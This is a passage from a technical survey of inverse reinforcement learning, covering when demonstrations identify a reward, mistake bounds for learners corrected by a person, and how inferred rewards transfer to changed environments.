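A learner can therefore be sure of zero regret in every environment only if its evidence determines the reward up to positive scaling and a constant. If the evidence can never distinguish two non-constant, non-equivalent rewards, then in some environment no policy is optimal under both, and the learner has positive regret there under at least one of them. The evidence does not have to rule out the empty reward R0, under which every policy is optimal. An optimal person's behaviour never rules out R0, however many environments the learner watches them in. Amin and Singh accordingly count any answer as correct if the true reward is constant.

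Adding known task rewards removes the exception. If a task adds 0.5 to B, a person with R0 goes right and a person with R1 goes left. More generally, if two rewards differ by more than a constant, the gap in value between some pair of states is different under each reward. A task reward that offsets the average of the two gaps makes one state better under the first reward and the other state better under the second.

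The third standard turns into the second here even for a learner that acts optimally in every environment but does not store a reward function anywhere. We could have it choose between B and each of a series of gambles between A and C, and watch where it switches. Its choices would reveal the true reward as precisely as the person's own choices would, so its policies must contain that information in some form.

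How much the learner has to know depends on the tasks it may face. The table shows this for rewards on the three outcomes.

| Possible tasks | What the learner must know |
|---|---|
| The original junction | That A is at least as good as B |
| Any single choice between two certain outcomes | The ranking of A, B and C |
| Any environment | The reward up to positive scaling and a constant, unless it is constant |
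| Any environment with any known task reward | The reward up to a constant |

For rewards on transitions, the remainder is larger and includes more than shaping and scaling. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives an example of two rewards that do not differ by shaping and scaling, yet rank all policies in the same order under all transition probabilities. In both, only one action in one state earns anything. The first reward gives that action 1 if the agent stays in the state and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state, and the second reward swaps these numbers.

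This is because, in any given environment, the average reward for that action is either positive under both reward functions or zero under both. If it is positive, a policy is better the more often and the sooner it takes the action, whichever reward function is true. The two average rewards differ by a scaling factor that depends on the environment. The first is twice the second if the action always keeps the agent in place, and half the second if it always moves the agent.

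### When the learner chooses the tasks

A learner that can decide where to watch the person can reach this degree of identification quickly. Amin and Singh describe a search for a learner that can set the transition probabilities at will:

1. Pair up the states and, in each pair, let the person stay or switch to the other state. This shows which of the two is better, and half the states drop out. Repeat until only the best state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
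2. For every other state, let the person either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst state.
3. If the person takes the gamble, make it less attractive next time, and otherwise make it more attractive. Each round halves the range in which the state's value can lie.

A single experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on the scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it takes seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to measure the rest.

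Task rewards make the search simpler still. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0 and assume that all others lie between −1 and 1. In every other state, the person can either stay permanently or move permanently to the reference state. By raising or lowering the task reward of each state, the learner finds the point at which the person switches between staying and moving. Seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. A learner that acts on these estimates has a regret of at most 0.02 in any task, if we measure value as a weighted average of the rewards received.

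Amin and Singh acknowledge that few real experimenters have this much control, and they also study a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments. It picks the environment that would eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards in the worst case. They prove that this greedy rule eliminates nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy can guarantee, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

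They tested the rule on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells in which the learner could place the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Walls cannot create gambles, but they can change distances, which has a similar effect because discounting makes a distant reward worth less, much as uncertainty does. In one example, the agent prefers a cell four steps away to a better one eleven steps away, which bounds the ratio of their rewards. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error for any cell was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the algorithm. These figures measure the error in the recovered reward, and the loss from acting on that reward could be smaller.

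### When someone else chooses the tasks

Usually the tasks simply come up. Amin and colleagues allow an adversary to choose them and ask how often the learner will act badly. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary presents an environment and a task reward, both of which the learner knows. The choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares the policy with the best one for the task. If the regret is no more than ε, the round ends.
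4. If the regret is larger, the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

Their example is a self-driving car. The task reward may be for completing a parallel park, while the unknown reward represents good driving in general. A car that parks perfectly but boxes in its neighbours has made a mistake. The person only has to notice that the mistake exceeded ε and show what they would have done. They don't have to explain what good driving is or say how bad the mistake was.

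The simplest case has one unknown number. At the two-door junction, let θ be the value of A minus the value of B, with θ between −1 and 1. Each task adds a known bonus to the right door. The learner acts as if θ were the midpoint of the range it still considers possible, and after a mistake it discards the half on the wrong side of the midpoint. Suppose θ is 0.6 and ε is 0.05.

| Bonus | Learner's estimate | Learner goes | Person would go | Regret | Range afterwards |
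|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | right | left | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | right | right | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | right | left | 0.08 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | left | right | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |

The estimate is now 0.625. The learner still chooses the wrong door if the bonus is between 0.6 and 0.625, but its regret is then at most 0.025, which is too small to count as a mistake. So after three mistakes, the learner cannot make a fourth, whatever the bonus.

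### Why the number of mistakes is limited

With d unknown numbers, an ellipsoid takes the place of the interval. The learner starts with one that contains all rewards between −1 and 1, and acts optimally for the reward at its centre, c, plus the task reward R. Let η be the *state occupancy* of the learner's policy, which records the discounted share of time it spends in each state, and let η* be the person's. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, so a mistake means that

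(θ + R) · (η* − η) > ε,

where θ is now the whole vector of unknown rewards. The learner's policy was optimal for the centre, so

(c + R) · (η* − η) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward and leaves

(θ − c) · (η* − η) > ε.

This places the true reward on a known side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre. The learner then replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains that half. With d unknowns, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))), so each mistake removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume when d is ten.

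The shrinking has to stop, because the learner never discards a reward that is within ε/2 of the true one in every state. Comparing the initial volume with that of the small region that always survives gives a limit on the number of mistakes M:

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the learner faces. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, d is the number of features, so the limit does not depend on the number of states.

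No method can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that asks about one unknown at a time and sets each task reward so that the two options look equally good given what the learner knows. Any learner then chooses wrongly about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that unknown. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at least of order d log(1/ε). For ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only five expected mistakes. The lower bound grows with d and the upper bound roughly with d², which leaves a large gap.

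The protocol needs a tolerance because the lower bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If every loss counted, however small, the adversary could cause mistakes forever by offering options ever closer in value. This learner therefore meets a relaxed version of the finite-mistakes grade, in which the policy's regret is eventually at most ε instead of zero. The theorem does not limit when the last mistake can happen, because the adversary can present any number of easy tasks before a hard one.

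In practice the person may be able to show only a single course of action, not a whole policy. Amin and colleagues have the person take over in the state where the learner chose a bad action, because a demonstration from the beginning of the task might never reach that state. A single demonstration may still be unrepresentative by chance, so the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each update. This raises the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

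### Total regret

Counting mistakes gives a loss just above ε the same weight as a disastrous one. Related research on online inverse linear optimisation adds up the losses instead. The learner again recommends an option from a changing set, under an unknown reward that is a weighted sum of features, but it sees the person's choice in every round. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue and colleagues (2025) describe how the best bounds on total loss over T rounds improved from order √T to d⁴ log T and then d log T, and give an efficient method that achieves the d log T bound.

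*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) removes the dependence on T. If the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1, the lowest expected total loss a learner can guarantee is of order √d. The average loss per round therefore falls in proportion to 1/T, and the expected number of losses above ε is at most of order √d/ε. For a fixed ε, this bound grows much more slowly with d than the ellipsoid bound, but it is worse when ε is very small. The learner also needs feedback after its successes, not just its failures.

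Another 2026 paper, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, reports constant total regret and finitely many mistakes for problems such as scheduling, where the options are whole-number solutions. When there are only finitely many possible options, an adversary cannot make the difference in value between the best and the second best arbitrarily small.

### Few mistakes without identification

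A learner that chooses its tasks can identify the reward and then act well in any environment, while a learner whose tasks come from elsewhere makes a limited number of mistakes but may never identify the reward. If the adversary presents the original junction every day with no task reward, the learner makes at most one mistake and then always goes left, without learning how much better A is than B. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about online inverse linear optimization, where the learner cannot accurately infer any part of the objective that never affects which action is optimal.

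R1 and R2 are the simplest example of the difference. A learner that can choose its tasks would offer the person a choice between A and C. A person with R1 takes A and a person with R2 takes C, so this one task distinguishes the two rewards. A learner that can't choose its tasks may wait years until C is on offer, but it loses nothing in the meantime, because both rewards recommend the left door. When the choice does come up, the learner may get it wrong once, but the person's correction then shows which reward is correct.

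Amin and colleagues also prove a converse. If no task could lead the learner into another mistake, its estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state. Such a learner has approximately identified the reward, just as a learner that acts optimally in every environment has identified it exactly. But the learner cannot reach this point by itself, and it cannot tell from a long run of successes that it has done so, because the tasks may simply have been easy.

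A learner that can choose the task reward but not the environment falls between the two extremes. It can identify the reward only if its available policies lead to sufficiently different state occupancies.

The limit on mistakes is useful only if the person can tolerate that many. A thousand small errors over a lifetime might be acceptable from a scheduling assistant, but a single error by a car could be fatal, and the proof assumes that a new task follows every mistake. The proof also assumes that the person's underlying reward never changes and that every demonstration is optimal. One bad demonstration could make the learner discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains the true reward, and the algorithm has no step for recovering it.

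### The parallel for world models

Similar theorems show that an agent that performs well across many situations must have learned how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has a known utility function and makes a decision that does not affect the rest of the environment. For almost all such problems, the agent's optimal policies under a large set of changes to the environment determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility. Policies with low regret determine these relations approximately. For example, a doctor who can treat patients well on any new ward, without trial and error, must know roughly how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. If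 an agent achieves every goal of up to n successive steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, its policy determines each transition probability p to within √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, this error bound is 0.1. The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues, much as Amin and Singh offer a person a gamble. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise or see only part of their environment.

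None of these theorems shows that an agent has learned what a person wants. Richens and colleagues point out that any two of environment, goal and policy can reveal the third. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy, whereas their method infers the environment from the goal and the policy, so it needs the goal as an input. Richens and Everitt likewise assume that the utility function is known and never changes. An agent that can achieve any goal on request may have an excellent model of the world but no information about which request would serve the person best. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give an example from MountainCar, a standard simulation of a car in a valley. They trained some agents on goals about the car's position and others on goals about its velocity, and extracted nearly identical world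 models from both groups.

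## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

A learner that receives corrections can recover from a wrong guess about the reward. Often, however, it watches people in one environment and then acts without corrections in another. A car, for example, may learn on a test track and then drive in a city. The transition probabilities, the discount factor or the available actions may differ between the two environments. Even if the learner knows exactly how the new environment works, it has to rely on the reward it inferred in the old one.

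### The junction after a change

Suppose someone changes the two-door junction so that the left door leads to B and the right door leads to C. The learner has watched the person only at the original junction, so it cannot distinguish R1 from R2. Under R1, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, so left is best. Under R2, C is worth 3, so right is best. No policy is optimal under both rewards.

| True reward | Regret of going left | Regret of going right | Regret of going left one time in three |
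|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| R2 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

A learner that has settled on R2 when R1 is true goes right and loses 1. A learner that treats both rewards as possible can hedge by going left with probability p. Its expected regret is then 1 − p under R1 and 2p under R2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, which limits the expected regret to 2/3. The same hedge works if C can have any value between 0 and 3, because the regret is greatest at one end of that range. But the person's behaviour at the old junction places no limits on C, and without limits no hedge can bound the regret.

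Transfer can also fail when the target environment contains nothing new. A learner that settled on R3 at the rebuilt junction, where the left door led to A or B with equal probability, loses 1 at the original doors if R1 is true. Tossing a coin, the best hedge between the two rewards, loses 1/2. The person's choices depended only on the average of A and B, but the learner now needs to know which is better.

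### Where the dynamics differ, anything is possible

Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that generalises the second example. It applies whenever S′-redistribution leaves the data unchanged, as it does for all three standard models of the demonstrator. More generally, it applies to any data that depend on the reward only through Q or the values of policies. Let p be the transition probabilities in the training environment and q those in the target. Take any reward R, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action where p and q differ. Then there is a reward R′ that produces the same data as R and satisfies

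E_q[R′(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a)

for all those states and actions. In other words, the data place no constraint on the average reward of an action in the target if its results there have different probabilities.

For a given state and action, R′ must keep the old average under p and have the average L under q. This gives two linear equations for the rewards of the possible next states. They can conflict only if the left-hand side of one is a multiple of the other's. Because the probabilities in p and q each add up to 1, that happens only when p and q are equal.

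Even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large loss. At the rebuilt junction, the person behaves the same way under every reward that makes A worth 1.5 + k, B worth 1.5 − k and C worth 0. R1 has k = 0.5 and R3 has k = −0.5. If the left door now leads to A 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, it is worth 1.5 + 0.02k. For k = −100 this is −0.5, so a learner with that reward goes right and loses 1.51 if R1 is true.

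Skalse and Abate use a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. Their general result is that if the training and target dynamics differ for even one action in one state, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy are as far apart in the target as this distance allows. Their example is a grid that wraps around at its edges. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. In the target every move succeeds. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards. In the target,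 an agent maximising the first reward goes right, while one maximising the second goes left.

A change in the discount factor causes similar problems through potential shaping, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. Even a tiny change can matter. Suppose shaping adds 900 to the reward for the first step of a two-step route and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for the second. These cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.89 they add 10 to the route's discounted return, which may be enough to make it look better than a direct route.

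These theorems concern the worst compatible reward, which a learner may have good reason to reject. With k = −100, B would be worth 101.5 and A −98.5, which is an implausible explanation for someone's choice of door. If we know that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the left door stays better than the right one as long as the left door leads to A between 42 and 58 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate also discuss learners that prefer simple or sparse rewards. Such a learner may transfer well with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse, but the guarantee comes from that assumption rather than from the demonstrations.

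### Changes that do no harm

A new starting state is harmless if the demonstrator could reach every state in the old environment and the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in each. Skalse and Abate call this kind of transfer trivial. A policy that takes the best action in every state remains optimal wherever the agent starts, because the starting point affects only how often it visits each state. The guarantee fails if the agent starts in a part of the environment that the demonstrator never entered.

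Removing options is also harmless if the demonstrator was optimal and never used them. The demonstrator's policy is still available and is at least as good as any other that remains, so the learner can copy it. Adding options may not be harmless, because the old behaviour may not show whether the demonstrator would have wanted them.

Other changes are harmless only for certain kinds of reward. If the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state, there is nothing to redistribute, and the lemma no longer applies. Shaping can still mislead the learner. Suppose the left door leads to room A and the right door to room B, and the person stays for good in whichever room they enter. Room A gives a reward of 2 per step, room B gives 1, and γ = 0.9. The learner might infer that turning left is worth 18, turning right is worth 9 and the rooms are worth nothing. This reward differs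 from the true one only by shaping, so both predict the same behaviour. But if someone swaps the doors, the learner still turns left and ends up in room B, with a return of 9 instead of 18.

### Two demonstrators in different environments

A second person with the same preferences would turn right at the swapped doors, exposing this mistake. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) works out when two demonstrators are enough to identify the reward. It assumes that both maximise the same reward plus an entropy bonus, that the reward depends only on states and actions, and that the learner knows both policies exactly.

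Since each policy determines the reward up to one soft value V(s) per state, the two demonstrators provide two expressions for the same reward. Setting them equal gives

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) − α log π₁(a | s)

for every state and action, where the subscripts refer to the two demonstrators and their environments. Only the soft values are unknown. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 equations for 200 unknowns, but many of the equations may be redundant. The *rank* of the system is the number of independent equations. It can never exceed 199 here, because adding a constant to every reward changes the soft values but not the behaviour.

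Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum, 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Cao and colleagues had given an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check. A computer can calculate the rank from the transition probabilities and discount factors before anyone collects demonstrations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank always reached the required 35.

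The example of the two people at the doors does not quite meet the condition. With three states, the junction and the two rooms, the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4. The learner can find out how much better room A is than room B, but not how pleasant the junction is, because everyone passes through it exactly once, whatever they choose.

Rolland and colleagues prove that in some environments, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward up to a constant without further assumptions. This happens when part of the state changes on its own, like the weather, because a reward that depends only on that part never affects anyone's choices. A person who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it will behave alike if neither can control the weather. This matters for economics, where models often include prices or demand that the decision-maker cannot influence.

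### Good behaviour without full identification

A learner at a third junction may not need to know how pleasant the junction is. If each door leads to A or B with some new probabilities, and the person stays in the room as before, the learner can choose the right door using any reward that fits both demonstrators. But if the new building has a corridor from the rooms back to the junction, the learner also has to decide whether to return, and that depends on how pleasant the junction is.

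Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of transfer. If observing a third demonstrator in the target environment would not narrow down the reward any further, then every reward that fits the first two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in the target. Otherwise, some compatible reward leads to a suboptimal one. In terms of ranks, the system for all three environments must have a rank exactly |S| higher than the system for the first two, because the third demonstrator adds |S| unknowns and the extra equations must determine only those. In the building without a corridor, the ranks are 7 and 4, which gives the required difference of 3.

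This is a somewhat stricter version of the common-policy condition for a particular kind of evidence. A demonstrator with an entropy bonus has only one optimal policy, so all compatible rewards must lead to exactly the same policy in the target environment, including how often it takes each action.

In one experiment, agents moved across a windy grid with 400 states. The wind direction was part of the state and changed by itself. The reward was not identifiable, but four demonstrators with different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind distribution, and adding more demonstrators made no difference. Another experiment used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two demonstrators gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the condition for transfer still held for a third environment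 with much larger fluctuations.

Restricting the form of the reward can make it identifiable again. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features (its sales, capital stock and investment), the behavior of the two demonstrators was enough to identify the reward exactly, with no free constant.

Two demonstrators can also differ only in their discount factors. Their behaviour is enough to act optimally under any third discount factor, provided that some action *commutes* with all the others. Two actions commute if the order in which the agent takes them does not affect where it is likely to end up. An action that leaves the agent where it is always commutes with the others. The dynamics must stay the same, so this result would help a learner serving a more patient person in the same building, but not a learner that moves to a different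 building.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on where the agent is, a learner cannot misread a preference for room A as a preference for turning left. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this restriction, which is meant to ensure that only the learned potential absorbs the effects of the training environment. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition law in a given set.

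Their proof needs a *decomposability condition*, which says roughly that if we know the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state for every possible transition, we can separate the two functions up to a constant. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this condition too restrictive and hard to verify. They propose another one for discount factors close to 1:

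rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random transition matrices meet this condition with high probability. One singular value of P − I is exactly zero and all the others are close to 1, so a small change in P would not lower the rank further. They therefore conclude that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is sound in principle and that its poor transfer in some experiments has other causes.

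The criterion is too weak to support that conclusion. Suppose there are two states, and the next state is state 0 with probability 3/4 and state 1 with probability 1/4, whatever the person does. Then P − I has rank 1, as required. But the person's actions don't affect the next state, so they reveal nothing about the reward, and the learner could infer the exact opposite of the true one. The proof misses this case because it averages over the person's actions.

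Rolland and colleagues state a condition that uses the differences between actions instead. Let Tₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and let D be the matrix formed by stacking the differences T₁ − Tₐ for every action a other than the first. If a state-only reward exists, a single demonstrator with an entropy bonus identifies it up to a constant if and only if D has rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example, every difference is zero, so the condition fails.

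Random matrices are much less reassuring about this condition. In a large random environment, every action scatters the agent almost evenly over all the states, so any two actions have nearly the same effect. The largest singular value of the difference between two independently drawn transition matrices is about 2√(2/|S|), or 0.06 for 2,500 states. The rank may still be as high as possible, but the evidence is weak. A maze is more informative because each move leads to a particular neighbouring cell.

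Zhang and colleagues also suggest using different algorithms to recover the reward and to learn the new policy in the target environment, which does not depend on their criterion. The first algorithm learns only from its current policy's experience, while the second reuses old experience. They argue that reusing old experience makes recovering the reward unstable but saves effort when learning the new policy. They tested the combination on mazes with rearranged barriers and on a simulated four-legged robot with disabled or lengthened legs, and reported significantly better transfer.

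### When the demonstrators are only nearly optimal

Because a learner never knows a policy exactly in practice, it can only find a reward under which the observed behaviour looks nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that in this case the rank condition for two demonstrators guarantees very little.

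Their counterexample has two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learner has inferred the negative of this reward. The first demonstrator acts in the environment just described, where actions make no difference. In the second environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 1/4, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount κ.

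The first demonstrator is exactly optimal under the learned reward, and the second is suboptimal by an amount that goes to zero as κ does. The rank condition still holds for every κ above zero. The learner then enters a third environment, where state 0 always leads to state 1, and from state 1 the agent can stay or go back. The learned reward makes it prefer to leave state 1, the only place where the true reward is positive. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81. For comparison, without an entropy bonus, the best policy would collect a discounted total of 9.5, averaged over the two starting states, and a policy that always leaves state 1 would collect 5.

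The learner would not have made this mistake if it had known the policies exactly, but the difference in behaviour that it needed to detect is tiny. For κ = 0.01 and α = 1, the second demonstrator takes the better action in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from a coin toss with a 95 per cent confidence interval would take roughly 190,000 observed choices in that state.

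The remedy is to measure how much the two environments differ, not just whether they do. In each environment, the changes to the reward that would not affect behaviour form a *subspace*, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. The changes that neither demonstrator can reveal lie in both subspaces. Constants always lie in both, and under the rank condition nothing else does. But if the subspaces are almost parallel in some other direction, the two demonstrators together can barely reveal a large change to the reward in that direction.

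*Principal angles* extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to that first pair, and so on. For two environments, the first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the counterexample it approaches zero as κ does.

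Suppose each demonstrator's regret under the learned reward is at most ε̂. The true reward then lies within a narrow band around each of two sets of compatible rewards. If the bands cross at a wide angle, the region where they overlap is small, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin. This geometry leads to a bound on the regret in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor:

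regret ≤ ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the possible rewards and the environments. The angle alone multiplies the error by 2 at 90 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree.

The other constants can be much worse. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the product of just two factors in the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether better ones are possible. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential growth with the planning horizon. The theorem is more useful for deciding where to collect demonstrations than for certifying a particular learner.

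They also prove a guarantee for a single demonstrator when the target is close to the training environment. The bound depends on the largest principal angle, which is small when the transition probabilities are similar. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that even the smallest change can ruin transfer, because here the reward cannot depend on the next state, its size is limited, and some regret is acceptable. If no regret were acceptable, a single demonstrator would not be enough, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown in 2023 that zero regret throughout any full-dimensional set of transition laws, however small, requires identifying the reward up to a constant.

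In their experiments, two demonstrators crossed a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The learner then had to act in a south wind, or with no wind and relabelled actions. Transfer improved as the training winds became stronger, because stronger winds made the two training environments more different. The experiments used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per demonstrator, which shows that these methods can need a lot of data even on a grid.

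### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

The rank conditions determine which rewards fit the evidence, but a learner with limited data also has to deal with estimation errors in both environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the reward and planning in the target jointly, instead of taking the obvious modular approach of estimating the reward from the demonstrations and then treating it as correct when planning. The learner has demonstrations from the source environment and a record of states, actions and next states from the target, but neither dataset includes rewards. The dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy may differ between the two environments.

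The method relies on an anchor, such as a fixed reward for withholding treatment, rather than resolving the ambiguity of the reward, so any mistake in the anchor carries over to the target. The theory also assumes that the demonstrator follows the entropy-bonus model, that the set of candidate functions contains the true ones, and that the data cover the situations that matter. In particular, the demonstrations must include the states and actions a good policy would reach in the target.

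The method uses two sets of Bellman equations, one for the source environment and one for the target, where the recovered reward enters. It is a *minimax* method because the learner searches for functions that satisfy both sets, while test functions are used to find where the equations fail. The modular version solves the source equations first, and any error left over from that step directly affects the target's reward. The *coupled* version solves all the equations together, and Hao and colleagues prove that the direct effect of this leftover error then cancels, to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities of both environments remain.

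With infinite data the two methods give the same answer. For finite data, the coupled method satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(average squared error in Q) ≤ 4M₁ √(2 log(2N₁/δ) / n₁) + 4M₂ √(2 log(2N₂/δ) / n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of transitions observed in the source and the target, N₁ and N₂ count combinations of candidate and test functions, and M₁ and M₂ grow with the planning horizon and with gaps in the data. The regret is at most a constant times the square root of this error. To halve the bound on regret, the learner therefore needs sixteen times as much data from both environments. The bound for the modular method shrinks at the same rate, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that coupling is better in every finite sample.

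They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. Patients responded differently in the target than in the source. The learners had 25,000 episodes from the target but as few as 2,500 demonstrations from the source. With 2,500 demonstrations and the least random target policy, coupling cut the average squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because most of the errors that coupling removed had not affected the choice of treatment.

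A variant of the coupled method started from the modular solution and corrected it. Its recovered reward had an average squared error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method and 4.8 for the fully coupled one, yet its regret was also 0.168. In this simulator, the accuracy of the recovered reward was a poor guide to how well the learner treated patients.

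## How small errors become large losses

In the sepsis simulator, large errors in the recovered reward hardly affected the choice of treatment. But a small error can lead to a large loss. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and has the right behavioural model. In practice neither assumption holds, so pragmatic reliability is useful only if nearly correct data and a nearly correct model lead to nearly optimal behaviour.

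### When the person's rationality is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a learner cannot avoid a wrong behavioural model by assuming none and inferring both the reward and how the person acts on it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which can be any function that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

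Every reward fits every policy under some planner, because we can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. If a person at the two-door junction always goes left, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | Best door for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best door | R1 | Left |
| Takes the worst door | −R1 | Right |
| Goes left whatever the reward | R0 | Either |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the act of going left, 0 otherwise | Left |

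A learner that settles on the second row goes right, with a regret of 1 if R1 is true. Watching the person in other environments would not help, because someone who always minimises −R1 behaves exactly like someone who always maximises R1. Hedging helps only a little, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy, some reward makes the learner's regret at least half of the largest possible regret. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret at the junction is 2, and tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1.

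The usual remedy for such problems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that this preference does not single out the true one:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running the planner on the reward gives π.
2. A few more lines turn π into the pair "does π whatever the reward" and R0. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one.
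3. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward, and another inside the planner to cancel it, gives a pair that also fits. The opposite of what the person wants is therefore about as simple as what they do want.

They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the empty one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to include many such details. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could encode the true pair as a single symbol. The problem with the minus signs is harder to avoid, because they add almost nothing to the program's length in any ordinary language.

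Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a machine to do the same. One weak assumption is that people usually take the better option when a choice is easy and they understand it. This is enough to remove the second row of the table. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption, but behaviour alone cannot prove it, because what people say about their wishes is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses everything could produce the same statements.

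### Wrong models that still lead to the right action

A learner that assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational can still learn to act optimally when the person actually follows some other rule. Skalse and Abate showed in a 2023 paper when this works. Provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally, the learner recovers the right optimal policies for every possible reward if and only if the person takes the best actions most often in each state, whatever the exact frequencies.

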